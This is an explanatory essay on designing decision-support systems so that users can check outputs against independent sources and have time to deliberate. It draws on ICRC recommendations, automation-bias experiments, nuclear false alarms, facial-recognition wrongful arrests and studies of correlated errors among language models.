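# Designing decision-support systems so that users can check outputs against independent data and have time to deliberate

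## The two requirements and the errors they are meant to catch

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis, prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Radiologists, police officers, insurance staff, child-protection workers, pilots and military commanders use such systems. The output can be a score, label, summary or proposed course of action, which the user can accept or reject.

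That choice means little if the user cannot tell a wrong output from a right one. Two design requirements address this problem. Users should be able to check an output against data the system did not produce, and they should have enough time to do so and to think about the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by armed conflict, has proposed both for military systems. Much of the evidence behind them comes from aviation and medicine, where psychologists have studied since the 1990s how people behave when a machine advises them.

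### Systems that advise and systems that act

Radiologists in breast screening examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and flag those that look abnormal. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways of adding AI to this work. The software can replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise read each image, sort the examinations by likely cancer prevalence before a radiologist opens them, or show its findings to a radiologist who has yet to decide. The third use is the plainest form of decision support. The same program might serve in all three roles, so whether it counts as decision support depends more on how people use it than on its code.

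*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US armed forces' Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with data from many sources to help identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. In a hypothetical example from the ICRC, a system of this general kind predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and poses a threat, and advises striking it with long-range artillery. A commander then decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*.

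In practice the distinction can gradually disappear. A commander who approves every recommendation has become what the ICRC calls a human rubber stamp. The tank example comes from the ICRC's observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC also explains there how people become rubber stamps. One complex system can merge several steps of analysis that separate people used to carry out. The person at the end then has only to judge whether to trust the system, which gets harder with every step the system takes over.

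### How the ICRC words the requirements

The wording developed over about eighteen months. In October 2023 Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote that users should cross-check any output across multiple sources. They also defended "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing an operation to reduce civilian casualties. Zhou and Greipl, of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, stated the two requirements together most concisely in an August 2024 blog post. They argued that users need to be able to understand and question what the system shows them. They proposed "enabling human users to cross-check AI DSS outputs against data from another source" (DSS stands for decision-support system) and ensuring that users keep "adequate time and space to critically engage with the system outputs".

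In April 2025 the ICRC turned these ideas into recommendations, in an annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the sixteen matter most here:

- Recommendation 2 concerns developers. They should build interfaces that present information coherently, without overwhelming the user, and that allow the user to challenge the output. The ICRC's means to this end is transparency: users should be able to understand how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight each dataset carries and how current it is.
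- Recommendation 13 concerns users. They must assess information from all sources reasonably available, and they must not treat an output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, such as whether a building is a lawful target. They need to cross-check outputs against "all other reasonably available intelligence", for decisions about detention as well as targeting.
- Recommendation 15 concerns armed forces as organisations. They should consider how to maintain tactical patience, which may involve slowing down at certain points in planning to preserve time for deliberation.

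The ICRC's demand for cross-checking is much stronger than its demand for time. It wrote "must" and "need to" about cross-checking, but "should consider" and "may involve" about time, so an army could comply with recommendation 15 by considering the matter and changing nothing. Zhou and Greipl had treated the cross-check as something the design should make possible, whereas recommendation 13 makes it the user's duty. The details for developers in recommendation 2 mostly concern explaining how the system works, and such explanations contain no new data about the world. A developer could therefore follow the recommendation closely and still leave the user with nothing to check the output against.

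Neither text requires the other source to be independent, meaning that its errors do not tend to occur in the same cases as the system's. The ICRC calls its recommendations preliminary, and they do not bind states, but it derives them from existing duties under the law of armed conflict, such as the duty to take all feasible precautions in attack.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a doctor might recall a healthy patient because the software marked a harmless shadow, or miss a tumour in an image where the software marked nothing.

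Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Both have killed people. In 2003 operators of the American Patriot air-defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. According to Stewart and Hinds, investigators found that the operators had been trained to trust the software. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the opposite error occurred on the USS Vincennes in 1988, when the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of such distrust. A second source helps against either error, since it can also confirm an output that the user wrongly doubts.

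An early experiment showed that a machine's advice can strongly influence people even when better information is in view. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could err, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

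The aid did not flag six events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. The aid also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these (about 65%), and only one student followed none.

These students did not think the aid was infallible. They estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

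Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the new errors but increased the total, which is the reason to look for a way to check the aid instead of scrapping it.

In a follow-up with 144 students, also in Skitka's report, neither kind of error fell when participants were told in training that they must verify every directive, saw the word "Verify" beside each one, or worked with a second crew member. Training that explained errors of omission and commission lowered the number of wrong directives people followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but they missed as many unflagged events as before.

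Students using a simple simulator are weak evidence of how professionals behave, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a more realistic test in which pilots behaved similarly. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display showed a false engine-fire message. The pilots had been told beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, but the same pilots later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

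The best-known figures in medicine come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

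| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong with the image in front of them. The size of the drop does not carry over to a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

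Later work suggests that expertise can sometimes protect users completely from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of cases unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the marks. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group had only 30 readings, so this result shows only that the effect can disappear for some experts on some tasks.

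Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, a task that 702 members of the public of similar age and education had done earlier. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The researchers' statistical model estimates these rates at 8.3% and 18.2% when only rounds with wrong advice are counted. Training may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they were surveyed.

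The paper gives nearly equal figures for under-reliance, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures need careful interpretation because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. The total therefore seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

### Why each requirement needs the other

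Without a second source, extra time only lets the user study the same information for longer. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the three features that distinguished friend from foe was hidden, so nobody could have verified the advice from the picture, however long they studied it. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their error counts for that reason. A commander who has a target recommendation and no other intelligence is in much the same position. The commander can reread the recommendation and look for contradictions in the system's explanation, but if the system drew on an outdated record, the explanation may be coherent and still wrong.

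People tend not to check a second source when they lack time. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, but a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, and the students had to keep steering throughout. Even a little extra effort can put people off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took more effort. Zhou and Greipl hold that automation bias is particularly acute when people have little time to assess, cross-check or challenge an output. That is plausible, but experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that its effect may depend on the task. Whatever the effect on bias, users still need enough time to complete the check.

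Some sources do not exist until someone has taken the time to compile them. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The commander of US Central Command later explained, "We did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life." A pattern of life is a record of who comes and goes around a place and when, and observers can compile it only in real time. Stewart and Hinds add that old footage of Kabul would not have been a substitute, because the Taliban takeover had changed how everyone in the city moved.

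Defenders of faster systems argue that if software shortens the tedious steps, people have more time left for the decision itself. Stewart and Hinds reply that time matters at every step, because planners come to understand a situation by working through it, and someone who receives a finished plan has skipped that work. Their reply is strongest where the slow step is observation or understanding, and weaker where it is a search through records, which software can shorten. Zhou and Greipl accept that AI could gather information about the presence of civilians more quickly. The armed force then decides whether to use the saved hours for deliberation or for more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, decision support is a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

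Having time and a second source does not guarantee that people will use them. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, an average of 12.5 minutes each. All had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, optionally, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The harm from each wrong recommendation that a physician read was probably larger than these averages suggest, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's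 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the lower-scoring group received sound advice on half of its cases.

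## What makes a second source independent

A second source can correct a system only if it is right in at least some of the cases where the system is wrong. A separate screen or a different supplier does not guarantee this, because two programs from rival companies may read the same outdated record. A radar and a heat sensor from the same company, however, may almost never fail together.

A second source is independent of a system if it is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong than in other cases of the same kind. Independence should therefore be judged by how the source performs on cases the system gets wrong. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate sources usually agree by both being right. A mistake that both make because of a common cause, such as relying on the same outdated database, is a shared error.

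### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose an armed force has to classify 1,000 sites, of which 200 are military and 800 civilian. Its system flags 90% of the military sites and 10% of the civilian ones. That makes 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 69% of the 260 flags are correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, gives the same answer and is easiest to use with odds. Before the system reports, the odds that a site is military are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the system flags military sites divided by how often it flags civilian ones. Here the ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

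A second source adds one more multiplication:

odds after both reports = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio of the first report × likelihood ratio of the second report

The last term applies only to sites that the system has already flagged. If the second source is independent, its ratio for those sites is the same as for all sites. An independent check with the same error rates as the system therefore also has a ratio of 9, which raises the odds to 81 to 4. It confirms 162 of the 180 correct flags and only 8 of the 80 false ones, so 95% of confirmed flags are right.

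Suppose the check draws on the same database as the system. It confirms 98% of the correct flags but also 80% of the false ones. The ratio of these rates is only about 1.2, and 64 false flags remain. Of the flags it confirms, 73% are right, barely better than with no check. The table also includes a check about halfway between these two.

| Check | Correct flags confirmed (of 180) | False flags confirmed (of 80) | Confirmed flags that are right |
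|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Same database | 176 | 64 | 73% |
| Repeats half of the false flags | 169 | 40 | 81% |
| Independent | 162 | 8 | 95% |

Testing each source separately would not reveal the problem. The same-database check repeats 64 of the system's false flags, but if it wrongly flags only 16 of the other 720 civilian sites, its overall false-alarm rate is 10%, the same as the independent check's. To detect the difference, a buyer has to collect cases where the system was wrong and count how often the check was wrong too.

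Staff might even prefer the same-database check, although it is the worse one, because it agrees with 240 of the system's 260 flags. The independent check agrees with only 170 and rejects 18 real military sites. The same-database check's confirmations are nearly worthless, but users should pay attention on the rare occasions when it contradicts the system. About four in five of the flags it rejects are false, the same proportion as for the independent check.

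### How sources come to share errors

The simplest reason two sources fail to be independent is that they use the same data. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes the case of Jason Vernau, whom Miami police accused of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. Facial recognition software had correctly identified Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had been there that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque. A second facial recognition program run on the same clip would have confirmed the match, even if its design was different. Checking the time stamp of the transaction would have exposed the mistake. Outdated data can do the same kind of harm, as a target database reportedly did in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

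In circular reporting, one piece of information reaches the user by two routes and looks like two separate pieces. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, which their organization has taken up. Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties, and a facial recognition search wrongly returned Williams's photo. The bank's investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition software. Police in the other two learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, "a suspect in" the first county's investigation. They could easily have taken this for a person's recognition backed by another force's suspicion, when both came from the same search. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

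With a record of provenance, the detectives could have seen that they had only one source. Such a record shows where a piece of information came from, when someone collected it and how they processed it.

A third way to lose independence is to check one AI model with another that learned from similar material. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards:

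- On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%.
- On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but choosing a model from another company gave limited protection against shared errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they differed in company and design. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch those that remain.

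The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, but exam writers usually try to make some of them attractive, so part of the agreement may come from the questions. The study also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it does not directly measure how often a second model catches the first one's mistake. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether a building is military, has only one possible wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

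In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too, along with these shared errors. But if 15 models were each right only 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

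A second model may not be an independent source even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at marking work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given instructions meant to prevent those errors. The study did not establish why, but one possible reason is that the human markers, whose marks served as the standard, disagreed with each other.

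People also lose their independence when they see the first answer before forming their own. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which a computer gave fingerprint examiners a ranked list of possible matches. The examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print was near the top of the list. The ranking influenced them even though they had the prints and the skill to compare them. A later section covers designs that make the person judge first.

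### Satellites, radar and three false alarms

Missile warning is a clear case of engineers choosing sources that fail in different ways. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes the American design. Satellites first detect the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a missile track on radar. Conversely, in October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile, but falling debris does not produce the heat of a launch.

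Engineers use the term "dual phenomenology" for pairing two sensors that respond to different physical phenomena. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, has used it to set the threat level after a satellite detection, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*.

The system needs such a check because its sensors have to be sensitive enough to miss nothing. Duty officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a more senior conference, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

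One of the four occurred on 9 November 1979, when warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Someone had loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a live computer at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that analysed the warning data. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the attack did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at more than one command centre. But those centres all received NORAD's data, so the extra screens added no evidence. Officials discovered the mistake when they checked the raw satellite data, which showed no launches, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

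On 3 June 1980 a chip failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. When there was no attack to report, this equipment continually sent messages reporting zero missiles, to test the line. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m., screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and more eighteen seconds later. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

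Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to each post, and those displays showed no missiles. The numbers fit no plausible pattern of attack and differed from post to post. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the cause, the same fault produced another false warning.

The decisive check in both alarms was comparing NORAD's processed results with the raw data that went into them, rather than comparing satellites with radar, because neither alarm began with a sensor. A faulty chip later in the process could not affect the raw data. But raw satellite data would have been useless for catching an error caused by sunlight on a cloud, since NORAD's analysis would have contained the same mistake. A source that is independent for one kind of error can therefore be worthless for another, so designers have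 to work out what might go wrong before they can choose a check.

The 1980 incident also showed that a check can exist without being part of the procedure. The duty officer's instructions had been to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After the incident, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data under most conditions. NORAD also installed a display that let its own staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other posts. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 incident, it built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

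The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor. Soviet satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that rising missiles would stand out against black space. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this view also reduces glare, because light reflected from clouds passes through more of the atmosphere. That night, sunlight reflected from clouds still led the system to report five missile launches.

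The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, later explaining that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He could not simply wait for an independent check from radar, because most of the time for a decision would have passed before radar could detect any missiles. Forden and colleagues write that satellites could detect a launch from the American missile fields tens of minutes before the missiles rose above the horizon of Soviet radars.

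### A witness shown the face that the software picked

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for thirty hours. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, police ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photo among the possible matches. Detectives then put the photo in a lineup with five others and showed all six to a security contractor, who picked Williams.

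The police appeared to have two sources, a software match and a witness. But the witness, a contractor, had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same poor footage that the software had searched. Both lacked any detail that was blurred in the video.

Even a witness who saw the crime is not a fully independent check on a facial recognition match. The software is designed to find faces that resemble the one in the picture, so when it picks an innocent person, that person is usually a lookalike whom a witness is also likely to mistake for the culprit. The other photos in the lineup tend to look less similar. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post, "Of course they're going to pick him." The lineup therefore tends to fail in the same cases as the software, even if the witness doesn't know about the search.

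Yu and Wessler count fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, at least seven involving lineups of this kind. The true number is unknown, since police seldom disclose these searches. The Washington Post found detailed records at 23 police departments, and 15 of them had arrested people after a software match with no independent evidence linking those people to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own rules. Few departments keep such records, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

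A lineup that includes the person matched by facial recognition would satisfy a rule that requires only separately collected evidence. Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" after a match. The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to make clear that a lineup does not qualify, because a witness can be misled by the same resemblance that produced the match.

Robert Williams's case led to a much more precise set of rules. They appear in the settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

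- Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, on a facial recognition match alone or on a match plus a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime.
- The lineup may not include an image derived from facial recognition, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person.
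- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.

A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each match. They look at the same images as the first examiner, so their approval adds little independent evidence. The rules sensibly treat a match that all three accept as only a lead.

The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads since 2017. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the police may not propose weaker rules before then.

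Detroit police have since made far fewer searches. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. The department attributes the decline to its new policies. Use had begun to fall before the settlement, but the steepest drop came in the year it took effect.

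Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the count does not show whether officers found independent evidence when they had a match. The department told BridgeDetroit it has no figures on how many searches led to arrests. It confirmed completing the audit but could not immediately supply a summary of the findings. The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests contains none in Detroit after February 2023. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* reports a lawsuit alleging one in January 2024, also before the settlement. The lack of later cases in these sources is encouraging but weak evidence, since wrongful arrests can take years to come to light.

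Events in Florence, Kentucky, suggest why enforcement matters. The Washington Post found four arrests there without independent corroboration. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a fraudulent cheque, to sue a Florence detective. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached trial. In 2025 a judge dismissed a similar suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested when she was eight months pregnant, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

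### When fully independent data is missing or too expensive

Fully independent data may not exist, or it can be expensive to obtain and maintain. Russia's missile early-warning system is an extreme example. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, most of its satellites had failed or outlived their service lives, and the rest could watch American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Russia had also lost an important radar station in Latvia when the Soviet Union broke up. Russian officers understood the value of a second sensor, but the country could not afford to keep the system running.

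This objection has less force in policing. In most of the wrongful arrests that the Washington Post examined, police did not use independent information that was easy to get. They could probably have cleared the suspect by checking an alibi, comparing tattoos or following up evidence they already had. In one New Jersey case, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

A partly independent source can still help when full independence is out of reach. Two satellites with the same kind of sensor share many weaknesses, but sunlight seldom dazzles both at once if they watch from different positions. Forden and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the Soviet Union added a second group of satellites in a different orbit. Arms Control Wonk (2008) argues that eliminating false alarms may be an even more important reason for having two satellites than tracking missiles in three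 dimensions.

A source can also be independent but cover only some of the possibilities. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. A missile on that path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russian satellites monitored the missile fields in the United States and detected no launches there, but they could not monitor the oceans for more Tridents. Forden and colleagues think the satellite data must have persuaded Russian leaders that a coordinated attack was unlikely, but the leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

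Adding partly independent AI models as checkers soon brings little further benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how sentences relate to each other, and found that together they were about as informative as 2.2 independent votes. Under a standard formula, n voters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones if every pair has the same correlation ρ between their errors. A correlation of about 0.39 reduces nine votes to 2.2. At that correlation, two models are worth about 1.4 votes, and no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. A second model is therefore worth adding if it is cheap, but the benefit of adding another has almost disappeared by the ninth.

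Disagreement among similar models is still a useful warning. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, while the majority was right on 84.3%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model was right. Counting votes would not identify that model, but a user who saw the disagreement could check the text of the law. The warning is less useful the more often models also disagree when the majority is right.

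A poorer source that does not share the system's data can be a better check than a good source that does. In the 1,000-site example, a crude independent check might confirm 80% of military sites and 30% of civilian ones. It would leave 24 false flags, and 86% of the flags it confirmed would be right, compared with 73% for the more accurate check that uses the system's own database. It would also reject 36 real military sites, so it suits decisions in which acting on a false flag does more harm than missing a true one.

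## Showing users the evidence and making it cheap to check

An independent source helps only if users can reach it from the screen easily enough that they bother to check. If a system shows only a label and a percentage, users have to start every check from scratch.

### From the screen to the source

In the ICRC's tank example, a commander who wants to check the system's label should be able to start with the image the software classified, which might show a gun barrel or only a blurred rectangle. The image needs a record of which sensor took it, where and when, and how it was processed, because even a sharp picture of a tank is little help if it is six hours old. The screen should also show evidence against the label, for instance that the vehicle is in a farmyard and that the software's second-ranked label was "tractor".

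All of this comes from the system's own data, so it can reveal that the software misread an image, but not what the image didn't capture. To find out what is missing, the commander needs a source outside the system, such as a link to a drone operator who can look at the farmyard now.

The system's 85% confidence also needs explaining. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked eight chatbot users what a confidence percentage meant to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A track record would be clearer, such as a note that 170 of the last 200 vehicles with this score turned out to be tanks.

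Chatbots often mention evidence without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers. Of those that contained something checkable, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% included a web address. The real gap may be smaller, because the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen.

Showing users a passage from the source is more useful than only naming the source, provided that the passage contains the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) proposes testing whether the passage is enough on its own to reproduce the answer. When the researchers asked language models to pick out the sentences that supported an answer, about half of the selections failed, which leaves the user to read the whole document. A good passage should also be short,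 and finding one can be slow and expensive. One method, which needs more model calls for documents with more sentences, took over two hours on texts averaging 9,000 tokens (word fragments) and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question.

### Explaining an answer is not the same as verifying it

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer. Most explanations instead show how the system reached that answer. Suppose a program wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases behind that label, which praise the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show how the program chose the label, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to learn that the critic thought the film was terrible. If the question is where Albert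 Einstein was born, however, the reader can verify the answer from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia.

Fok and Weld's example of a good explanation is a marked path through a maze. Finding a way out can take a long search, but anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, they know that this path fails, but not whether another one exists.

Fok and Weld's main evidence is a table of 29 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the pair did not outperform both. In the last three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations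 allowed verification themselves, after the results had appeared.

On this view, an explanation for a single decision does not have to describe how the system actually works. A marked path is equally useful however the software found it. An accurate description can also mislead users, who may accept a wrong answer because the reason sounds plausible or reject a right one because the reason is poor.

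Many decision-support systems predict things that nobody can verify in time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will come to harm. Fok and Weld accept that chance limits verification of such predictions. Users can still check the inputs, for example whether a record belongs to the right family or whether an old allegation proved false.

### Explanations that helped only in the hardest mazes

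The maze example comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), one of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

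In the first experiment, with 340 participants, highlighting reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. The estimate for the 25 × 25 mazes leaned towards a benefit but was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that people weigh effort against reward. Highlighting a route saves almost no effort in a small maze, which is already easy, but it saves people a long search in a very large one.

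Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighting, but people who got them followed wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighting, and about as often as people who got no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people tried this version. Over-reliance also fell when 114 participants could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

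These results support Fok and Weld but add a condition, since the highlighted route clearly helped only where it saved a lot of work, even though it allowed verification in every maze. The experiments were also unusually favorable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a real system that misreads an image seldom shows where it went wrong.

### When a check is worth its cost

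A simple formula captures this trade-off. A check pays, on average, when

p × d × L > c

Checking an output is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals a wrong output, L is the loss avoided by catching the error and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, the check reveals 80% of errors, and each error caught saves 100 units. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units per output, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

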